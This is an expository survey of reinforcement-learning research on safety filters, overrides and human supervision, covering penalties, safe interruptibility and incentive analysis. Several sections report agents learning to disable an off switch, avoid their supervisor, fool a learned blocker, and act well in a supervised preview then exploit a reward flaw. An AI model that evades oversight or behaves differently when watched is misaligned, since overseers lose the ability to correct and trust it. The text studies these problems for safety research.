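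The penalty also has an upper limit. Suppose the station stands near an edge, and an untrained robot that tries to reach it triggers two overrides per attempt and docks one time in twenty. Ignoring discounting, an attempt is worth 0.05 × 100 − 2c, so if the penalty c is above 2.5, the robot does better turning in circles in the middle of the table. A practised robot that docks nine times in ten and triggers one override in ten attempts would gain from the trip even at a penalty of 800, but that penalty would have stopped it from practising. A designer can avoid this problem by starting with a small penalty and raising it as overrides become rare.

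### Four ways to store an overridden step

Krasowski and colleagues compared penalised and unpenalised records in their benchmark. Every record contains the next state and basic reward that followed the executed action.

| Name of the record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As received |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | As received, minus a penalty if the proposal was unsafe |
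| Safe action | Executed | As received |
| Both | One entry for each action | Penalty on the entry for the unsafe proposal only |

Despite its name, the naive record is valid for a policy gradient agent. The penalised record is also valid, because the agent can treat the penalty as part of the environment's reward. The safe-action record is not, because it scores an action under a policy that did not choose it. Researchers had not settled on one record. Of the 16 general-purpose methods in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues that used one of the four records, eight used the naive one, six added a penalty and two stored the safe action.

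The benchmark's two tasks were balancing a pendulum upright and holding a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) at a fixed point in a vertical plane. The researchers added random disturbances and computed in advance a set of states within which the controller could always keep the system. They ran five learning algorithms ten times each. Three were off-policy (TD3, SAC and DQN), and two were versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for discrete actions.

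No filtered agent violated the safety limits, whereas unfiltered agents were still violating them after their returns had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions gave the highest average return and the lowest intervention rate of the three kinds of filter. Adding a penalty improved both replacement and projection, and a constant penalty was enough. Penalised agents had the highest returns and the fewest interventions of the four records, and their returns exceeded the average of the unfiltered agents.

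Storing the executed action helped agents under projection but harmed them under replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection changes the action less, so the agent might have chosen the result itself. A random replacement can be an action the policy would almost never choose. The effect was prominent with PPO, as expected for an on-policy method. They recommend using the penalty wherever possible, and storing the safe action only with off-policy learners.

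Both tasks suit penalties, however, because the goal lies in the middle of the safe region, so a penalty for straying towards the limits pushes the agent in the same direction as the reward. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other tasks the penalty may need careful tuning or may fail, because the agent can find an unintended way to collect reward or learn the wrong goal.

### Many proposals, one action

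A projection filter causes another problem, which a suitable penalty can solve. In the steering example, proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.4 and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Suppose the best steering angle is 0.2. An agent that proposes 0.9 should steer less, but a slightly smaller proposal still becomes 0.4 and earns the same reward, so nothing in its experience shows that steering less would help.

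Random exploration helps only when the agent's proposals are already near the limit. If proposals vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 per cent of them fall below 0.4 and let the agent learn the value of gentler steering. With the same spread around 0.9, only about one proposal in 3.5 million falls that low. When there are several controls, the loss affects only the direction at right angles to the limit. The agent can still learn to move its proposals along the limit, unless it is in a corner where several limits meet.

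The consequences depend on the algorithm. TD3 is an actor-critic method, so it trains two networks together, an actor that chooses a single action for each state and a critic that estimates the returns of actions. The actor improves by following the slope of the critic. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives all aliased proposals the same value, so its slope across them is zero. If the filter is part of the actor, the filter's own slope across them is zero. Markgraf and colleagues show that the filter's slope always has this defect, whereas a critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors may leave enough slope for the actor to move. This explains why projection inside the policy did more harm.

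Markgraf and colleagues prove that where the designer places the filter does not change the updates of an agent that draws its actions at random and estimates only the value of states. This is because the learning rule scores the proposed action either way. Their proof covers A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, but not PPO itself.

The experiments used the pendulum, the quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles, and a building's energy system that had to balance comfort against electricity costs. Each setting had seven training runs. With TD3 and no remedy for aliasing, placing the filter in the environment was clearly better than placing it inside the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged. With A2C, the two placements gave the same returns, as expected from the proof.

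### Making the correction informative

A constant penalty doesn't remove aliasing, because proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 cost the same. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction does. A common choice is

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for a proposal of 0.9 and 0.01 for one of 0.5, so the agent has an incentive to move towards the safe range. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents in earlier studies often did better with such proportional penalties than with constant ones or none, including in tests on a real quadrotor.

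If the filter is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward can't fix the filter's zero slope. One remedy is to add the squared correction directly to the actor's loss. This treats each step in isolation and can move a proposal only to the boundary of the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict all future penalties from the current proposal. An actor also trained with this critic can move its proposals further inside the safe range, where later corrections are less likely.

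Both remedies improved TD3 on all four tasks, and the better of the two always equalled or beat a penalised agent with the filter in its environment. However, they took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as placing the filter in the environment. The main comparison shows each remedy at the best of four values of w, so a designer who can't try several may get worse results. On the pendulum, a large w greatly reduced the performance of the agent with the filter in its environment.

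The navigation task shows a drawback of penalties. Its shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles, and every remedy made A2C slightly worse. An agent that explores at random can't stay close to a limit without sometimes crossing it. If the best steering angle is 0.4, right at the limit, and the agent's proposals have a standard deviation of 0.1, aiming at 0.4 triggers an override half the time. To reduce that to about 2 per cent, the agent must aim at 0.2. A penalty therefore keeps a noisy agent away from limits even when staying close to them would earn more reward.

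Two methods from 2026 build similar corrections into PPO and related algorithms. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a differentiable filter. They added an "anticipation loss", the squared distance between the policy's average action and the filtered action, so that the policy would learn to propose the action the filter would execute. The filter relied on a network that predicted whether the robot would fall within the next 25 time steps, or half a second.

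Under random pushes and noisy actions, this robot completed more episodes than one trained by PPO without a filter or one with a learned filter that predicted only one step ahead. Predicting 50 steps ahead tended to make the filter overcautious and reduced returns. Ju and colleagues compared complete systems, so the longer prediction may explain more of the improvement than the anticipation loss does.

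Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid the abrupt switch between the agent's action and a safe one. Their method, AutoSafe, always executes a blend:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the state becomes more dangerous. If the safe steering angle is 0 and λ is 0.6, proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.2 and 0.36. Both are within the safe range but still differ, so the agent can learn which is better. The blend also shrinks the random variation in the agent's actions, here to 40 per cent of its original size, so the agent explores less in more dangerous states.

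The learning signal shrinks by the same factor and disappears when λ reaches 1. The blend also changes harmless proposals, turning 0.3 into 0.12. The formula for λ limits the probability of an unsafe action but does not rule it out, so the design allows a hard override as a last check. In simulated control tasks, AutoSafe was about as safe as standard filters and matched or beat other safe learning methods on task performance. Cao and colleagues also trained it on a physical cart that balances a pole.

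### Whether a filter lowers the best possible return

If the supervisor will always be present, the agent may not need a penalty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training under a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce the return that an agent can eventually achieve safely. The theorem's two conditions define a perfect filter, which executes only safe actions (those certain to keep the agent in states from which it can stay safe) and leaves safe proposals unchanged. Zhang and colleagues rely on this theorem in their proof for FAITH.

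The proof compares an agent that may propose anything to a perfect filter φ with an agent that may choose only safe actions. If V(s′) is the best return obtainable from the next state s′ and γ is the discount factor, the best return from the present state s satisfies

max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

The two sides are equal because the filter can output only safe actions, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The best returns of both agents therefore satisfy the same equation at every state, and they are equal because discounting gives this equation only one solution. A learning algorithm that comes within ε of the best return with the filter also comes within ε of the best safe return.

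A penalty for overrides doesn't change this optimum. An agent whose proposals are corrected could achieve the same result by proposing the corrected actions itself, without being penalised. The loss in the navigation task needs another explanation, such as random variation in the agent's proposals.

The result depends on several conditions:

- **The filter must not be overcautious.** If it blocks safe actions, the best permitted return may be lower, as for the robot that had to dock closer to the edge than its supervisor allowed.
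- **Training must begin in a safe state.** From some states no action prevents a failure, so the filter has nothing safe to execute.
- **The filter, the environment and the reward must stay the same over time.** A person who grows tired or more trusting breaks this condition, as does a blocker that the designer keeps retraining.
- **The learning algorithm must converge.** The theorem only carries over guarantees that an algorithm already has. Those that Oh and colleagues cite include tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action. The theorem also gives no time limit, so aliasing may still make learning very slow.
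- **The same filter must be present after training.** The guarantee covers the agent and filter together.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among four pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained a SAC agent five times with each method. One filter worked like model predictive shielding and allowed an action if the backup policy could then stop the car within 100 steps. With this filter, the car committed no violations in any run. The agent did as well as the unfiltered one at reaching the goal and earned considerably more reward on the circle. Another filter, which needed less computation, relied on a learned estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than occurred without a filter.

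The count of zero covers only the task policy's training. The backup policy came from another agent trained for two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the task policy. Using this method on a real machine would require a good simulator or a backup controller from another source.

The humanoid robot of Zhang and colleagues learned its policy from the task reward alone, with no penalty for overrides. In one test, a push at the start of each episode could leave the robot unable to stay clear of a protected area. The filter raised the share of safe episodes from 22 to 85 per cent, but the average return fell from 123 to 80. The robot had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the area.

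Adding a filter to a finished agent that didn't train through it can greatly reduce the agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues also tested this on a simulated car task, where the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe episodes fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent. A new agent trained from the start with the finished filter did almost as well as the original, with a return of 18.5 and no unsafe episodes. These are averages of three runs, but the drop in return from adding the filter late is large.

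### What is left when the filter goes

Removing the filter from a trained agent can make it unsafe. Without a penalty, the policy gradient does not favour a safe proposal over an unsafe one that the filter would turn into the same action. An agent can therefore be optimal under a filter even if it proposes driving into the wall at every opportunity. Cao and Borrelli (2026) point out in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the safety guarantee, so the filter has to stay. Removing a mask can cause a similar problem, and Huang and Ontañón's agents selected many invalid units once their mask was gone.

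Even a low intervention rate can mean a serious risk over a whole episode. If each step independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of needing an override, the chance that a 500-step episode needs at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. On the charging table, the first unsafe step that nobody blocks ends in a fall.

Cao and Borrelli train a network to run without a filter. Their agent learns by imitating example actions instead of by trial and error. After each imitation step, several correction steps pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. In a simulated car race, this method reduced the share of episodes that broke the safety limits from 15 per cent under plain imitation to 1 per cent, at the same lap time. The best weighted penalty left about six times as many violations as this method. The conditions of their mathematical analysis did not hold in the race, and they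 attribute the gain to the data that the safer network collected as it trained. Because some episodes still broke the limits, the method reduces the dependence on a filter but doesn't replace its guarantee.

### Ending the episode at the override

A penalty can lead to a guarantee that holds for the agent without its supervisor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that ends the training episode with a penalty as soon as the supervisor intervenes. A backup policy then brings the machine to safety, but those steps don't enter the agent's record. The agent chose and carried out every action recorded before the intervention, so any standard learning algorithm can use the data without the corrections that overrides usually require.

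The supervisor compares the probability of harm if the agent takes its proposed action before the backup policy takes over with the probability if the backup policy takes over at once. The supervisor intervenes if the difference, called the advantage, exceeds a threshold η. Suppose a car is already skidding, and the risk is 10 per cent if the backup policy takes over at once and 10.5 per cent if the agent acts first. With a threshold of 1 percentage point, the agent may continue. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 5 per cent would also reject the backup policy's own action.

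The threshold also limits how much risk can build up. Each permitted action raises the backup policy's expected risk by at most η, so after T steps the total risk under supervision is at most the initial risk plus Tη. With an initial risk of 0.1 per cent, a threshold of 0.01 per cent and 200 steps, this limit is 2.1 per cent. The limit assumes that the supervisor's risk estimates are exact.

Wagener and colleagues show that if the agent comes within ε of the best return in this modified task, its policy has limits on both its risk and its loss of performance in the original environment, without the supervisor. The limit on risk is easiest to follow when no reward before the intervention is negative. Suppose the trained agent triggers an intervention in a share p of episodes and pays a penalty P each time. A second agent that behaves identically but switches to the backup policy just before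 each intervention would avoid the penalty and earn at least pP more. The trained agent is within ε of the best possible return, so pP can't exceed ε:

p ≤ ε / P

The supervised and unsupervised agents behave identically until the first intervention, so removing the supervisor can raise the probability of harm by at most p, the probability of an intervention in an episode. On the charging table, suppose an intervention reduces the return by 50 and the agent's return is within 1 point of the best. The agent then triggers an intervention in at most 1/50, or 2 per cent, of episodes, which also limits how often it can fall without the supervisor.

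The performance limit depends on how often a better policy would have triggered the rule. If the best available policy would trigger it in 2 per cent of episodes, it could lose up to 100 points in each of those for the missed docking and 50 for the penalty, or up to 3 points per episode on average. The trained agent would then be at most 4 points worse than the best policy. Raising the penalty to 500 cuts the limit on interventions to 0.2 per cent, but the possible loss grows to 13 points. Getting within 1 point of the best return is also harder when the agent loses 500 points for a single mistake.

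Ending the episode after an override can backfire if ordinary steps have negative rewards. In the five-room maze of Plisnier and colleagues, each step has a reward of -0.1, so an agent that fails to find the goal in 500 steps loses 50 points. If an override ended the episode with a penalty of 10, this agent would do best to trigger one immediately. The penalty would have to exceed the largest loss an agent can avoid by ending the episode early.

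The limits are also hard to apply to a particular agent, because a designer rarely knows the best possible return, which is needed to calculate ε. They explain why a penalty can make an agent safe on its own, but the designer still has to measure how safe a given agent is.

### Testing with the supervisor on and off

The direct test is to freeze the policy and run it twice from the same set of starting states, first with the supervisor and then without. The unsupervised run should take place in a simulator or somewhere failures do no harm, and it should use the policy as it will be deployed. If the finished robot will always take its most probable action, for instance, sampling actions at random in the test may exaggerate the risk.

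If an unsupervised run is too dangerous, the designer can use the share of supervised episodes with at least one override as an upper limit on the share that would fail without the supervisor. This works because the two kinds of run are the same up to the first override, but only if the supervisor catches every danger. If 300 independent episodes pass without an override, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of episodes with an override is below 1 per cent. A mask leaves no overrides in the log, so the program should instead record how much probability the unmasked policy gives to forbidden actions.

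The intervention rate is worth plotting throughout training, next to the return, because neither is enough by itself:

| Return, supervisor on | Return, supervisor off | Intervention rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near zero | The agent acts safely by itself in the situations tested |
| High | Low | High | The supervisor does part of the task |
| High | Low | Near zero | Overrides are rare, but each prevents a disaster |
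| Low | Low | Near zero | The penalty or the filter may have stopped the agent from exploring |

Some test episodes should start close to danger, because a supervised agent rarely gets beyond the point where the supervisor steps in and so has little experience of what to do there. The table robot, for example, could start facing an edge from 0.01 units away, even if the supervisor always turned it back at 0.04 units during training. The designer should also repeat the unsupervised test after any further training, because an agent that stops triggering overrides also stops receiving penalties. In Pong, a network that was no longer making the mistake forgot to avoid it.

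## Whether the agent learns to avoid its supervisor

A falling intervention rate usually means that the agent is learning to act safely, but it can also mean that the agent is learning to stay where its supervisor doesn't intervene. The learning rule largely determines which it learns, so two agents with the same reward and supervisor can learn opposite behaviors.

### A detour around a directive

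Plisnier and colleagues included a small two-state task in their 2018 paper on directed policy gradient. In the first state, action a1 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a2 gives no reward and leads to the second state. There, a1 gives a reward of 10 and a2 gives −10. The best plan is a2 followed by a1, for a total of 10. A supervisor then wrongly forces a2 in the second state, so going there now gives −10.

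The paper compares policy gradient with Q-learning and with Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of an action as its reward plus the value of what comes next, here without discounting. For the next step, Q-learning uses the best available action and Sarsa uses the executed one. Their values for a2 in the first state are therefore

Q-learning: 0 + max(10, −10) = 10

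Sarsa: 0 + (−10) = −10

The Q-learning agent still chooses this route over the certain return of 1 and loses 10 every time. The Sarsa agent chooses a1. The policy gradient agent also chooses a1, because it learns from returns, which are 1 for a1 and −10 for a2. If the policy gradient agent currently chooses each action half the time, the average gradient for the a2 logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−10 − 1) = −2.75.

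The Q-learning value of 10 depends on the agent having tried a1 in the second state before the directive came into force. If the directive had applied from the start, the estimate for a1 would have stayed at its initial value. With an initial value of 0, the Q-learning agent would have valued the route at 0 and avoided it too.

Plisnier and colleagues present the result as robustness to bad advice, which is accurate when the directive is wrong. But the calculation is the same when the directive is right. Suppose the reward of 10 comes from a shortcut that damages machinery, the reward doesn't count the damage, and the supervisor is right to block the shortcut. The policy gradient agent again learns to stay out of the second state, which does no harm here.

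Suppose the first state also has a third action, which switches the supervisor off for a penalty of 2 and then leads to the second state. The return is 8, so a policy gradient agent that discovers this action will learn to prefer it. This agent copes better with bad advice than the Q-learning agent does, but it also evades good supervision. The Q-learning agent values the supervised route at 10, so it leaves the supervisor on.

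### Learning as if interruptions had ended

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for agents that neither avoid nor seek interruptions, their term for overrides and takeovers. They describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designer gave the outdoor job the higher reward because it matters more.

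Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. In a history h, the supervisor calls for an interruption with probability I(h), and during the interruption the agent follows a separate policy, π_INT. A third quantity, θ, is the probability that an interruption takes effect when the supervisor calls for it. The executed actions then follow

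INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, even while the interruptions continue. This must hold for any I and any π_INT, under some schedule in which θ rises to 1. The agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Being *safely interruptible* is a stronger property than being *interruptible*. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a designer can make any policy interruptible by applying this formula.

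Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in tasks with a finite number of states, if every state is reachable from every other and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Its update uses the best next action, regardless of what the supervisor did. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, because its update uses the supervisor's action. Safe Sarsa fixes this by changing one term of the update, drawing the next action from the agent's own policy even when the supervisor executes a different one. In the two-state task, it would update the route with a1, the agent's own choice in the second state, and arrive at a value of 10.

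Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires some interruptions to fail, because a supervisor who always intervenes in some state prevents the agent from trying every action there. In one of their schedules, an interruption succeeds with probability θ = 1 − c/√n, where n counts the visits to a state and c is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. If every visit calls for an interruption and c is 1, about 200 of the first 10,000 interruptions fail. With c = 0.01, only about two fail, but the agent learns about the blocked actions much more slowly. Because c can't be zero, the agent must eventually carry out even the forbidden actions, so the guarantee is of no use for actions that must never happen.

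Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. They present this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. They leave open whether policy-search methods, such as policy gradient, are as easy to modify as Sarsa.

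*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines interruptibility for goals instead of learning algorithms. Under its definition, a goal that already accepts correction is also interruptible if the possibility of an interruption through a designated channel never changes which actions are best. The goal of maximising the supervised return in the two-state task fails this test, because the best first action is a2 without the directive and a1 with it.

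### What each learning objective counts

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a framework that covers masks, directives and takeovers alike. The standard description of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state, a reward function and a discount factor. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one more item:

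P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

Without a supervisor, the function's value is π(a | s). Under a directive, it is 1 for the required action, regardless of the policy. Under a mask, it is the probability the mixed policy gives the action. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor that inspects the agent's network before letting the agent act.

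When overrides lower the reward, an agent can lose less reward in two ways. It can move to states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that it triggers fewer overrides in the same states, for example by proposing actions that a filter accepts or by making its network look harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn the first an adversarial state incentive, and a tendency to learn the second an adversarial policy incentive.

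Here, an incentive is a property of training and does not require the agent to want anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes a training process, which produces a different policy if actions start to have different consequences, from a finished policy with frozen weights, which does not adapt.

Q-learning and the two kinds of Sarsa all estimate the value of executing an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but they calculate the next state's value differently. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward, don't need such estimates.

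| Learning objective | Example | Value of the next state | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | That of its best action | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same change as Safe Sarsa | Average over the agent's own choices | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Ordinary Sarsa | Average over executed actions | Yes | No |
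| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Not used | Yes | Yes |

The first two objectives lead to the policy that would be best without a supervisor. Ordinary Sarsa rates the current action as if the supervisor won't override it, but takes later overrides into account. An agent trained this way therefore avoids states where the supervisor will overrule it, but if it reaches one, it still proposes actions that the supervisor will block. For some supervisors, the equations for ordinary Sarsa have no solution, so the algorithm has nothing to converge to.

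Langlois and Everitt use short algebraic arguments to prove which policy each objective favours, and diagrams of cause and effect to identify the incentives. Kenton and colleagues list this study among several whose diagrams may be unreliable. Such diagrams can be trusted only if the rules governing the rest of the system don't depend on one another. A blocker that the designer retrains whenever the environment changes would break this condition. The algebraic proofs don't rely on the diagrams, but they assume a fixed supervisor function.

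### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid tasks for testing safety, two of which show the difference between these objectives. In the off-switch task, an agent must pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50, and it loses 1 for every step. One square of the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button elsewhere disables this interruption, but the agent must take a detour to reach it.

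Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 14. The direct route then returns 42 if nobody interrupts and −100 if somebody does, which averages −29 if both are equally likely. The detour always returns 36. An agent that counts interruptions will press the button, while one that ignores them compares 42 with 36 and leaves the button alone, which is the behaviour Leike and colleagues want.

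In the whisky task, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to a gold coin worth 50. The whisky earns 5 straight away, but afterwards nine in ten of the agent's actions are random, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. The agent should avoid the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on both tasks. They made the whisky grid smaller and biased the random actions away from the goal so that drinking was still clearly harmful.

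| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both tasks right, because the tasks have the same structure. In both, something other than the agent's policy determines the executed action. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa calculate the value of the next steps as if the agent's own choices will be carried out. This makes them indifferent to the off switch, but they also value drinking the whisky as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold. The other two algorithms use the actions actually executed, so they avoid the whisky but disable the off switch.

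Whether the agent learns to avoid its supervisor depends on whether the value of the later steps includes actions that the agent didn't choose. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to off-policy and on-policy learning, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

A designer can get both tasks right by recording a different action in each. If the record of the whisky task contains the action that the agent proposed, the random movement becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns that drinking leads to a long walk. If the record of the off-switch task contains the executed action, the interruption is not treated as part of the environment's response, and the agent ignores it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the change to the action depends on the policy solely through its action probabilities in the current state.

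They also ran a test in which a supervisor previewed the agent's behaviour in a simulation and blocked it from acting for real if it exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw in the preview and were stopped. Ordinary Sarsa chose a less valuable task without supervision. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the preview and exploited the flaw afterwards, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

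The policy incentive has also appeared with a blocker, a supervisor trained on human decisions. Langlois and Everitt cite the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce situations that fooled the blocker.

### What a policy gradient agent would learn

Langlois and Everitt did not test policy gradient. The conclusions below are inferences from their definitions and the policy gradient formula, and they depend on which valid record of an override the designer keeps.

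Suppose first that the record holds the proposed action and the agent's own probability for it. Let K(a | a′, s) be the probability that the supervisor executes a when the agent proposes a′. A proposal then leads to the next state s″ with probability

P(s″ | s, a′) = Σₐ K(a | a′, s) P_S(s″ | s, a)

where P_S describes the environment alone. To the learning rule, this is an ordinary task, so policy gradient maximises the supervised return. That is the reward maximisation objective, so the agent should have both incentives. It should learn to leave the whisky alone and to press the button, if it explores enough to discover what the button does. It should also learn to avoid proposals that trigger costly overrides and to repeat proposals that trigger profitable ones. The table robot did the latter when its backup policy steered better than it could.

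Unlike evolution strategies, policy gradient doesn't directly push the network to look harmless when a supervisor inspects it, because the gradient leaves out the effect of the weights on the supervisor's decisions. This protection disappears if the training record also includes the behaviour that the supervisor inspects and the reward that follows.

Scoring the executed action under the mixed policy also maximises the supervised return, so the state incentive is the same. In the two-state task, the push away from the second state is again −2.75. The policy incentive depends on the kind of advice. A mask or directive gives forbidden actions a gradient of zero, so the agent gains nothing by changing its preference for them. With soft advice, the agent can still learn to outweigh its supervisor, and this works equally well whether the advice is good or bad.

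Importance weighting estimates how the agent would perform alone, so it should create neither incentive. Suppose the directive in the two-state task takes effect only nine times in ten, and the agent would always choose a1 in the second state. The executed action is a1 on one visit in ten, with a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and a return of 10. On the other nine visits it is a2, with a weight of 0. The average is 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10, the same value that Q-learning finds, but it uses only a tenth of the data. Like safe interruptibility, this method works only if some interruptions fail.

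Some designers leave overridden steps out of the policy update but count their rewards towards the returns of earlier actions. Those rewards then don't reinforce or discourage the overridden proposals, but they still reinforce or discourage the actions that led to them. As with ordinary Sarsa, the agent should then have the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

The closest published evidence comes from Leike and colleagues, who trained A2C, a policy gradient method, on their grids. The agent learned to collect the visible reward well, but scored poorly on a hidden measure of the intended behaviour in the group of tasks that includes the off switch. A penalty for overrides would probably worsen this behaviour, because it gives the agent another incentive to avoid supervision.

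### When ignoring the supervisor is the wrong lesson

An agent that ignores interventions is easy to interrupt. It doesn't learn to disable its off switch or to avoid places where people can stop it, and when its goal is wrong, its repeated attempts reveal the problem. Such an agent is also useful when the supervisor is present only during training. Langlois and Everitt give the example of an autonomous car that someone prevents from driving off the road while it learns, but that must not rely on this help after training.

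However, in the two-state task, the same Q-learning agent returns to the second state in every episode, and the supervisor has to overrule it each time. If the record holds only executed actions and the supervisor always blocks a particular action, the agent never learns what that action would have done. It may keep proposing the action indefinitely and rely on the supervisor to block it. This takes up human time, and a single lapse of attention lets the action through. If the supervisor will always be present, an agent that accounts for being overruled can earn more reward and trigger fewer overrides.

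Orseau and Armstrong also consider a robot that is shut down at two o'clock every night. Its operators want it to prepare so that the shutdown disrupts its work as little as possible, but they don't want it to resist. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it can't prepare, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

This choice is avoidable if the agent is uncertain about its goal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent has reason to treat human overrides as a disadvantage if it regards its goal as settled and the overrides as interference with no corrective value. An agent that is uncertain about its goal and treats human decisions as evidence about it benefits from keeping the override available. In the two-state task, such an agent could conclude from the directive that the reward of 10 was a mistake.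 The argument weakens if the person's interventions are irrational or the agent is overconfident. It doesn't apply to ordinary policy gradient, which optimizes the reward as given.

### Tests in larger tasks

Even off-policy learners avoid their supervisor when the override itself supplies the reward. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied agents that receive −1 when the supervisor presses an emergency stop and 0 otherwise. In one test, the supervisor intervened if a simulated lunar lander descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with an existing method, RLIF, learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

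The supervisor's signal left too many options open. If a supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, only the best policy avoids all interventions. If it objects to a single bad action in a single state, a huge number of policies do, and many of them are useless. Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from an earlier policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, and penalise the agent for moving away from it. Their method, RIFT, maximises the discounted sum over all steps of

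−φ(s, a) − ω KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

where φ is the probability of an intervention and ω sets the strength of the second penalty. When ω is small, the agent first reduces interventions as far as possible and then uses the earlier policy to choose among the remaining options. This agent learned to land.

In experiments where all the supervisors were programs, RIFT outperformed RLIF on the lander and on two simulated walking and running tasks, especially when interventions were uninformative and the earlier policy was good. It also coped better when the supervisor reacted late. To check the explanation, the researchers built an earlier policy from the intervention signal alone. This policy succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT barely improved it, as the theory predicts, because it contained no information about the task beyond that signal.

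An override can also affect later behaviour without any new learning. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a simulated drone to reach a destination among moving aircraft. The drone could see only some of the traffic, so its network had a memory. During training, a supervisor took over at random times for 5 to 20 steps. The researchers left those steps out of the policy update, but trained the return estimates on what actually happened.

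They then ran each test flight twice from the same starting conditions, with and without a takeover. Some flights that succeeded without a takeover failed with one, even when the supervisor had steered sensibly. This was partly because the drone's memory had kept updating while the supervisor flew. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise identical uninterrupted one, collisions increased. Clearing the memory when the drone regained control made collisions even more frequent, because it also erased useful information.

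Fewer flights failed because of the takeover when the network was given its own last proposal and a signal showing whether the supervisor had replaced it. In the main comparison, the best design reduced the share of such failures from 23 per cent of flights to 7 per cent. In tests with a human operator and 40 flights per design, that share fell from about 65 per cent to between 21 and 25 per cent.

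Because this signal gives the policy information about supervision, the policy could learn to behave differently when supervised, although Conrad and colleagues didn't test for this. Leike and colleagues built a task that poses this risk. The agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and it loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if one is. It is supposed to take the long way round in both cases, but it earns more reward by taking the shortcut when there is no supervisor.

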